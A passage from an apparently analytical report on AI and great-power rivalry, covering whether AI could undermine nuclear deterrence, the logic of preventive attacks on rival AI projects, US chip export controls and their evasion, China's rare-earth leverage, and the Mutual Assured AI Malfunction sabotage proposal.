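3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy its silos.
5. Stop any missiles that survive.
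6. Overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks all of these are physically possible but have together been far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering, testing and paperwork that make military hardware costly, cutting its price by a factor of ten. A state with a large AI lead would pay the lower prices while its rival still paid the old ones.

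It could then afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites might detect the wakes of moving submarines. Other satellites would use lasers to search for stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. It could also keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, a 1980s idea that the United States abandoned because of its cost. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might reduce deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would make it easier for a leader to order a strike.

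By Pimpale's figures, two American rocket companies spend 28 to 48% of their budgets on research and development, 21 to 22% on administration and sales, and the rest on making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales work for free, costs would fall by roughly 50 to 70%. The assumed tenfold reduction in prices would also require the cost of making and launching rockets to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Some of that may be possible. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because a few buyers have to cover all the design and testing.

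A tenfold reduction would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile. In Pimpale's example of a winning position, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. The rival's missiles would also have to stay expensive. But if the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the American ones, as Asia Society estimates, Chinese engineers would soon get most of the same savings.

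Hendrycks and Khoja think such a small gap could suddenly become large once AI does AI research without human help. The leading state's greatest advantage would then be speed, since it could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could respond. Hendrycks told the Lawfare podcast that superintelligence might design a missile defence good enough to end mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first.

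### Submarines, launchers and plans that no one can test

Sam Winter-Levy, also of the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani answered much of this case in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Submarines are the biggest obstacle. They can stay underwater for months, anywhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers depend mostly on sound, and the sea is getting noisier while submarines get quieter. Nuclear submarines have collided because neither heard the other.

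AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors. But most underwater drones have limited endurance, and an attacker would have to place many of its sensors in waters where the defender could remove them. The defender could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as a decoy. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attack could fail if it missed just one submarine.

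One country's submarines can be much easier to find than another's. Between the 1960s and 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. This advantage did not last, and it never covered the rest of the Soviet arsenal.

Mobile launchers look more vulnerable to AI. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and machine learning is well suited to picking out a particular kind of truck. The launchers' owner can respond quite cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks, driving faster, or moving only at night and under cloud. In a crisis it might shoot down the satellites. A poorer state can afford most of these measures, and it doesn't need good AI to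 use them.

Hacking might disable a state's nuclear forces without first locating them. A command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from most bombs, but hackers could still break into the networks that connect it to the missiles. Fearon replies that such damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the target restored its communications. States already keep much of their nuclear command equipment off outside networks and could isolate it more strictly. Wildeford and Delaney also expect that countries behind in AI could protect their nuclear systems well enough to keep a credible second strike.

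If missile defence did become nearly perfect, a rival could stop relying on missiles. Fearon suggests that it might smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or leave them on the seabed near ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to large lakes such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China. Some of these measures would be effective but extremely dangerous. For example, a bomb hidden in a foreign city is much harder to guard than a missile in a silo.

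A strike could destroy most of a state's warheads and still fail. If an attack destroyed 95% of China's 600 warheads, 30 would be left. A defence that stopped 90% of those would let three through. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 30, the defence would need about a 99.65% chance of stopping each one, assuming its failures were independent.

Interceptor failures might not be independent, and Fearon and Pimpale disagree mainly about this. Cheap hardware lets an attacker send three interceptors at every missile, which guards against random faults but does not help if all three have the same software error or follow the same decoy. An attacker would want to find such errors in a full rehearsal, but it cannot rehearse against the real target. Fearon does not see how even a very advanced AI could give a reliable probability of success for thousands of steps that no one has tried together. Lalwani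 asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on the basis of the system's output.

Edward Geist makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book Fearon draws on. He argues from theoretical computer science that no computer, even a quantum one, could combine all the necessary sensor data, and that defenders can use decoys to make the problem as hard as they like. Results of this kind often concern exact answers or the worst case. Good approximations may be enough for many military tasks, but not for locating every submarine, because an approximate list leaves some out.

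Fearon's case is strong against a complete and reliable disarming strike, especially one on Russia or the United States, but weaker against temporary advantages. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than states can adapt their forces. Rivals can see new satellites and interceptors, which would probably give them years of warning, but they might not notice if a state got better at analyzing data it already collects. China could then be more vulnerable than it realized for months or longer, though an attacker would still have to trust its untested system enough to act. Smaller improvements may do more harm, because in a crisis a state unsure whether its weapons would survive has more reason to use them early, and its opponent, knowing this, has more reason to strike first.

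### The dilemma of when to attack

A state considering an attack on a rival's AI project has to judge whether second-strike capability will survive advanced AI. If it will, the project may make the rival richer and better armed, but it will not enable the rival to conquer or fully dominate a nuclear power. The state could then tolerate losing the race, so it has much less reason to start a war over it. It might still fear that the rival will lose control of its AI, which nuclear weapons do not deter.

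If a rival's AI will break deterrence, the state has a strong reason to stop the project, but it must act before the AI is that powerful, while the rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The state's motive to attack is therefore strongest when an attack is most dangerous. It can't wait until retaliation is impossible, because by then the rival will have won.

If leaders think that being disarmed by a rival's AI would be as bad as a nuclear war, attacking the project makes sense to them only when p × s is greater than r. Here p is the chance that the AI will eventually disarm their state, s is the chance that an attack now would prevent this, and r is the added risk of nuclear war from attacking. Suppose p is 30% and s is only 20%, since an attack that delays the project by a year or two may not prevent disarmament in the end. An attack then makes sense only if the added risk of nuclear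 war is below 6%. With the same s, leaders who put p at 90% would accept a risk of up to 18%.

The threatened state can also lower p more safely by improving its own nuclear forces. If more launchers, decoys and submarines brought p down from 30% to 5%, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 6% to 1%. This is the best answer to the second half of the dilemma, but Pimpale expects a state that is behind in AI to pay more for each new silo than the leader pays to defeat it, and therefore also considers sabotage and arms control. Building up also takes years, and a state in a hurry may choose quicker measures such as launching on warning. These leave less time for a decision and make a false alarm more dangerous.

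Leaders act on what they believe AI will do, and the two sides may believe different things. Washington might be confident that China's deterrent is safe while Beijing is convinced that AI will soon make it useless. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a related effect, in which beliefs about technological progress change the risks countries will take when adding AI to their nuclear forces. Mueller notes that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation and brought disaster on itself, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might plausibly feel similar desperation. Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military power of advanced AI. The American government has limited control over such claims, because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous change.

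Russia would lose more than any other country, including China, if AI made nuclear weapons useless, because it has the largest stockpile and, by most accounts, weak AI companies. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. An agreement between Washington and Beijing, or a successful threat by one against the other, would not remove that danger.

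### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash offer the fullest framework for judging when a state would attack. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes it, four things matter:

- how large and how fast leaders expect the shift in the balance of power to be;
- how effective the available kinds of attack are;
- what those attacks would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

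The first three correspond roughly to the benefit, delay and cost in the first section's test. The fourth can change the answer by itself. If leaders expect a war in five years whatever they do, they no longer think that holding back would prevent one, and may consider only whether they would do better to fight now than later.

The danger is greatest if leaders expect AI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and to give the first state a lasting lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. Clark therefore concludes that explaining to politicians how powerful AI may become, though normally a public service, may also make them more willing to go to war over it.

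Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues agree in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*. RAND's summary of that article lists nuclear deterrence among the reasons for optimism, along with leaders' habit of managing crises rather than escalating them. The conclusion that war is unlikely therefore depends partly on nuclear deterrence. It is convincing if deterrence holds, but we can't infer much from it about a world in which leaders have stopped believing in deterrence.

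Delaney's estimates look far more alarming. Multiplying the two from the first section gives a 42% chance of Chinese action. That figure covers any action that delays the American project by six months, including covert sabotage, whereas Burdette and Demelash estimate the chance of war. Both could be right if most of the attacks stayed too small to start a war.

Their other main finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this result. It fits the bargaining model described earlier, in which preventive conflict is more likely when one side starts far ahead. A state that already has the technology knows what it would be giving up, and may trust its new weapons to limit the damage from retaliation.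 But the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years in the 1940s and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

Most discussion of preventive attack is about China striking an American project that is about to succeed. If Burdette and Demelash are right, an American attack on China's project after the United States has succeeded deserves at least as much attention. China would still have its nuclear weapons when the American monopoly began. Bombing Chinese data centres would carry much the same nuclear risk as it does now until the United States had built the satellites, interceptors and underwater drones to counter those weapons. Building them would probably take years, even with very good AI.

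## Chip export controls as a way to hold back a peer without force

A state that fears nuclear retaliation can still refuse to sell its rival what an AI project needs. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of its best AI chips and the machines used to make them. No other state has tried for so long to slow a peer's AI, so these controls are the best evidence on whether economic pressure can hold back a peer when force cannot.

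### What the controls cover

An exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, to send China any chip above a set performance limit. The bureau has redrawn that limit several times. The first version, in 2022, depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and kept selling to China. The bureau later judged that these chips had "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in The Republic of Agora, 2025), and it tightened the limit in October 2023. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* points out that the 2022 rule also failed to account for companies making up for weaker chips by using many more of them, which is very inefficient but works.

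The restrictions on chipmaking machines were meant to stop China from making its own advanced chips. Chip generations are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer technology. The 2022 rule set its threshold at 14 to 16 nanometres. By September 2023, the Chinese company Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

Washington has sometimes loosened the controls too. Until January 2026, it refused almost all licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful model. It then began to judge applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that sales at the permitted maximum would give China more than 3.5 times the processing power it would otherwise have in 2026.

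Renting chips was a larger gap in the controls. For nearly twenty years the US government did not count cloud computing as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A Chinese company could therefore use a foreign data centre to rent chips that it could not legally buy.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the site will supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. About 760 H200s would reach it. By comparison, SpaceX's Colossus 2 data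 centre in Tennessee had the equivalent of 280,000 H200s in March, according to IAPS.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among connected data centres, because the rule counts those centres together. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made in foreign factories.

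The stated aim of the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The rule isn't a complete ban, since the agency promises to consider applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

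### How far behind China is

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the United States had acquired 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 10% of the compute but 18% of the chips, because many of its chips are weaker models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share at 77% and China's at 12%. The American advantage is about sevenfold by Epoch's figures and sixfold by RAND's, but the difference is too small to establish a trend because the figures come from separate studies.

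Other estimates are both higher and lower. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the advantage at about nine to one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is an attempt to count every chip China has obtained by any route, and is one of two estimates behind the strike model's starting share of 14%. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported much higher figures that Wu Hequan, a senior Chinese engineer, gave in September, with 21% for China and 46% for the United States. But Wu was describing general computing capacity, which is a poor measure of how many advanced AI chips a country has.

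China is further behind the United States in domestic chip production than in total compute. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, writes that in 2026 American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300, one of its best chips, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a higher estimate for Huawei, but still only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power this year and 2% next year. Both sources favour keeping the controls, but satellite images show a similar gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

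The gap between AI models is much smaller. Asia Society's low-end estimate is two to three months. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November that American laboratories lead by six to nine months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months as the controls tighten. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, rated China's models in August as equal to those of the United States and its allies. These assessments probably differ partly because people compare different models, as American laboratories have stronger ones that they haven't released.

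If a country's compute triples every year, as in the earlier strike calculation, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute is about 21 months behind. Even a nine-month lag is less than half that, so Chinese companies are doing much better than would be expected from their share of the world's chips.

### Ways round the controls

They have done this partly by using chips outside China. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using more of these chips in Thailand. He said Moonshot had probably trained its AI models on them, as ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had impressed Silicon Valley the week before.

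Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It now expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model takes twice as long but is only as big an improvement as before, Moonshot will fall another six months behind for every year that American companies keep up their pace. If it puts twice as many improvements into each release, it may only look further behind between releases. The first outcome is more likely for a company that has lost much of its compute, though Moonshot may still get some of its access licensed.

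The rule may also help American companies directly. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 fell by 7% in November. The rule can therefore widen the gap by making more compute available to American companies as well as by reducing China's supply.

Smuggling is hard to measure. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say their data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is over five times the capacity of Huawei's flagship site. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) values the restricted chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. The two figures probably cover different things, because 1.5 gigawatts of new Nvidia equipment would cost several times $10 billion. Nvidia's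 chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that the company had broken no trade laws.

Enforcement has been uneven. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the department. Officials blacklisted Megaspeed only on 23 November, after the affair had become a public scandal. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A government whose departments disagree and whose most valuable companies want to sell will enforce controls less reliably than the single decision-maker in the first section's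 test.

Chinese companies also make better use of the chips they have. Z.AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, released a model with 750 billion parameters in November and says it performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If so, Z.AI needs far less compute to run a model of a given quality. American companies can adopt similar methods and apply them to seven times as much compute, so these methods alone do not close the gap. But they make a fixed stock of chips more useful every year, and export controls cannot prevent that.

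### The dispute over distillation

Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) gives a developer part of the benefit of a rival's compute without access to the rival's chips. The developer avoids much of the expensive trial and error that went into the stronger model.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Kratsios had already said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and kept changing its means of access to avoid detection. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

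The Chinese defence is partly right. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and Kratsios accepted that there is a legitimate kind. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing products. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) also reports that American officials think some forms of distillation may violate intellectual property protections. The accusation is strongest where a company hid what it was doing, since a developer following normal practice would have little reason to disguise its accounts.

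Opinions also differ on how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American companies have now made distillation harder, and The Business Times reports that their safeguards are partly responsible for delaying Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The new limits on renting could push its release into 2027. The delay suggests that Z.AI depended on distillation to some extent, but one late model doesn't show how much the whole industry does.

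The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the U.S. government restricting access to chips while American laboratories restrict distillation, in which a company trains its model by copying a stronger one. The two efforts reinforce each other, because a company that can no longer copy needs more compute for its own experiments. But even if Chinese companies lost all access to American models, they could continue from what they have already learned.

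### China's answer through rare earths

China can also withhold things the United States needs. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts, and in 2025 it used this position to force a trade.

On 29 September 2025 the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. Ten days later China announced new export controls on rare earths, which it intended to apply worldwide. After President Trump and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea, Washington suspended its rule until 9 November 2026 and Beijing suspended its October controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Beijing also agreed to license exports of several minerals that it had restricted since 2023.

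China therefore got a new American restriction suspended for a year, mostly by withdrawing a new restriction of its own. It did not get the older limits on chips lifted. The United States eased the rules on H200s about ten weeks later, but Huang was also pressing for more sales to China, so the timing is only weak evidence that Chinese pressure caused the change.

The threat worked less well in 2026. Washington announced the remote-access rule on 15 November, six days after the suspension was due to end and shortly before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group calls the rule the biggest step on technology controls of Trump's second term, but expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep the United States from fully enforcing the controls.

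The first section's test helps to explain both decisions. Suppose a control delays the rival by eight months, which is worth 67 to a state that values a year of delay at 100. Lost sales and enforcement cost 20, and there is an even chance of trade retaliation that costs 50. The expected cost is 45, so the control is worthwhile. If retaliation would cost 100 instead, the expected cost rises to 70 and the state should drop the control. China's threat in 2025 apparently outweighed the value of a rule about subsidiaries, but a year later Washington either feared retaliation less or thought that limiting remote access was worth more. In both cases L, the attacker's loss from escalation, was far smaller than it would be in a nuclear war.

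China could also use rare earths to slow the American AI project. War on the Rocks reported that Chinese mineral controls had delayed some American data centres, but the United States still acquired 78% of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026. According to the strike model, the United States depends less acutely on Chinese minerals than China does on foreign chips, and could replace them more easily. A longer cut-off might do more damage, but China would lose customers and give them a strong reason to develop other sources.

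### The foreign companies the controls depend on

The United States relies on other countries to make AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the fast memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron supply other essential equipment. Epoch could estimate national shares of compute from customs records only because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

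American law applies directly to some foreign firms. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. It can therefore forbid TSMC to make certain chips for Chinese customers. TSMC has good reason to obey because it needs American machines and customers.

American law is a weaker substitute for allied cooperation when it comes to chipmaking machines. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes how Washington offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopted similar controls. Their officials can then inspect exports and prosecute violations, which American officials cannot do there. If the Dutch government let ASML sell China its best machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would lose its most serious handicap. Even with allied help the controls have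 gaps, and Chinese factories have kept restricted machines running because the controls on servicing are incomplete.

These countries bear part of the economic cost of the controls. ASML and Tokyo Electron give up sales to Chinese factories, and the Korean memory makers give up sales of their best products. The limits on renting chips also depend on other governments, including those of Malaysia and Thailand, whose data centres lose Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions and tighter limits on chip purchases for countries that tolerate evasion.

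The United States leads the chip export controls, but it relies on other states and uses law, rewards and threats to get their cooperation. Whatever the controls have achieved is therefore partly the work of a coalition, and probably overstates what the United States could do alone. China's control of rare earths is closer to a purely national instrument, and its clearest success so far was getting one American rule suspended for a year.

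### A longer lead or a more self-sufficient rival

Defenders of the controls argue that compute is China's main weakness and that the United States can exploit it without risking war. Feith notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained about the shortage of advanced chips. Their complaints are useful evidence because companies don't usually advertise their weaknesses, although the executives may also be asking their own government for help.

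The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, like other critiques, argues that the controls bought time but pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips and more efficient methods. Huang argues that China would depend more on American technology if it could buy more of it. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* reports concerns that broad restrictions weaken American companies without a clear or measurable gain in security.

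It is hard to tell how much of China's progress the controls caused. Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the main controls, but Chinese companies had less reason to buy inferior Chinese chips while they could freely buy Nvidia's. The controls probably gave Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had, but its output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

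Rhodium Group's projections allow a rough test of the critics' argument. In the looser scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, Washington enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell H200s. The table shows American compute in 2030 as a multiple of all the compute available to Chinese companies.

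| | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If the critics are completely right, and strict controls make China's chip output grow quickly instead of slowly, the American advantage in 2030 is fivefold with or without strict controls. The controls would then have neither helped nor hurt by that date. If China's output would grow at the same rate under both policies, strict controls widen the gap. The critics' case is therefore stronger for the 2030s, when a China with its own chip industry would no longer be vulnerable to this pressure.

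For people who expect superintelligence soon, the next year or two matters more. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in 2027, from six times China's compute to twelve times, which is equivalent to halving China's compute. That would set China back about eight months if its compute would otherwise triple each year, or a year if it would otherwise double. These delays are at or below the bottom of the strike model's range of one to five years, but export controls don't require a military attack.

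Whether eight months matters depends on what happens once AI can build its own successors without human help. Rhodium Group describes this as the centre of the American debate. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think this point could be only months away and might give the leader a decisive advantage, while Huang and others expect AI to develop more gradually. If Anthropic is right, a short delay at the right moment could decide which country gets there first, though it would not stop the other from getting there later.

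China's AI project keeps growing even in the projection that is worst for it. If American compute triples every year until 2030 and China then has only a seventeenth as much, China would still have almost five times the compute that the United States has today. With the same ratio but American compute only doubling each year, China would have about as much in 2030 as the United States has now.

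## Deterrence by threat of sabotage, and the proposal to build resilience instead

Export controls have slowed China's AI project without stopping it. A threat of sabotage might achieve more, because a rival's leaders may choose never to attempt superintelligence if they expect other states to wreck any attempt. The threatening states would then avoid having to carry out an attack that might fail or start a war.

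### Deterring a project and compelling it to stop

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat. Deterrence aims to keep an opponent from starting something. Compellence, a word he coined, aims to make an opponent act, which includes stopping something it is already doing.

Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence. A state that wants to deter an invasion can lay a minefield and wait. The opponent complies by staying where it is, and can say it never meant to invade. A state that wants to compel usually has to set a deadline, or start hurting the opponent and continue until it gives way. The opponent must then back down in public, and it has no reason to unless it believes backing down will end the pressure. American nuclear weapons help deter North Korea from attacking, but they have not compelled it to disarm.

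Trying to halt a rival's AI project could be deterrence or compellence, depending on the demand. The United States and China both already have large projects, so a demand to shut down the biggest data centres would be compellence. A demand never to let AI take over AI research completely would be deterrence, but only until one of them does it, which Anthropic thinks could be only months away. After that, the same demand would require a government to give up something it already had and probably valued more than any other technology.

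### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of the threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead sabotages a rival's AI project once it sees the project as an imminent threat, even if the rival has attacked nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

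MAIM is the strongest case against the view that peers cannot stop each other, because the attacker only has to spoil each attempt at superintelligence before it succeeds. The attacker can do this without winning a war, occupying the country or ending the project for good. The project's owner has to protect its chips, electricity, software, staff and suppliers all at once, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the time and effort this takes would set it back considerably in the race.

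The attacks would escalate in steps, as David Abecassis describes in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Covert sabotage would come first, followed by open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI sites, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the target several chances to back down. It also lets the attacker find out what works, since nobody knows how effective most of these methods would be against a large AI project.

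A red line is a limit that triggers the threatened response when crossed. Hendrycks's main example is an intelligence recursion, the stage at which AI does AI research without human help. He expects rivals to have time to notice and disrupt it. An appendix to the 2025 paper names two other critical capabilities, expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks.

MAIM also requires each side to leave its own project open to attack. If data centres were in remote places, a rival could strike them with fewer deaths and less risk of a wider war. Delaney adds that a government that wanted MAIM to work should not give its laboratories the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what the laboratories were doing and use hacking instead of missiles to stop them.

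Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make itself this vulnerable. Its AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies, which would have to accept the danger. Nuclear powers are vulnerable to each other mainly because missile defence is physically difficult, and the United States never liked that vulnerability. Poor security would also expose American models to thieves with no interest in keeping the peace.

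### Delaney's three premises

Delaney turns MAIM into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will mount attacks that delay the American project by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

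Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM accurately describes what will happen. The same figures give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay the American project by six months | 28% |
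| China delays the project and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China delays the project and the United States does not back down | 17% |

The last outcome is the most dangerous, and on these numbers it is about two-thirds as likely as success, so the third premise matters a great deal. In its favour, Delaney argues that Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that a settlement would leave both countries intact. Washington could also save face by saying that it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns. But American leaders might see a settlement as weakness, or they might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

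A six-month delay is a modest standard. Based on the strike model, missiles would probably meet it, but hackers might not. The second premise also includes this delay, so the 42% calculated earlier is the chance of the delay alone, and the 25% is the chance that China causes it and the United States then gives way.

The estimate leaves out the best result for MAIM, in which the United States holds back because it fears sabotage. China would then not have to attack, and the second premise would be false. Delaney recognises that the United States might choose not to race if it expected sabotage, but leaves this possibility out of the multiplication. The 25% is therefore closer to an estimate of compellence than of deterrence, and probably understates the chance that the threat of sabotage slows the American project.

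The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. Lowering each of the three estimates by 15 percentage points would give 11%, and raising each by 15 points would give 48%. Delaney acknowledges that the premises are not fully independent. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back, so the outcome in the last row of the table would be less likely if the Chinese government understood Washington well.

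Delaney thinks that whether MAIM would be good for the world depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the chance of making AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China against one the United States dominates. If a joint slowdown cut the chance of a catastrophic loss of control from 20% to 10%, a 25% chance of getting the slowdown would lower the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. The 17% chance of a confrontation would cancel that gain if about 15% of such confrontations ended in a war as bad as that loss of control. Nobody knows how much a slowdown would reduce the risk or how often a confrontation would lead to such a war, but MAIM looks much worse if a slowdown would do little for safety.

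### Whether a rival would believe the threat

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three RAND researchers, doubted from the start that the threat was credible. Mazarr explains that there were many targets, and that they thought neither country could be sure enough of its intelligence to justify starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney add that the threatened state can deter sabotage too. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and a state unsure its attack will work cannot make a very convincing threat.

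Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, a visible breach, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the means of retaliation would survive a first strike, whether the response would succeed, and whether states can keep control of the technology.

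Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard. They argue that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though its own assumptions have not held perfectly, and that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. A state that sabotages a project in advance does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and it does not have to identify an earlier attacker. The reply deals fairly well with those two conditions, but it does not show that the sabotage would work or that the target would accept it without responding.

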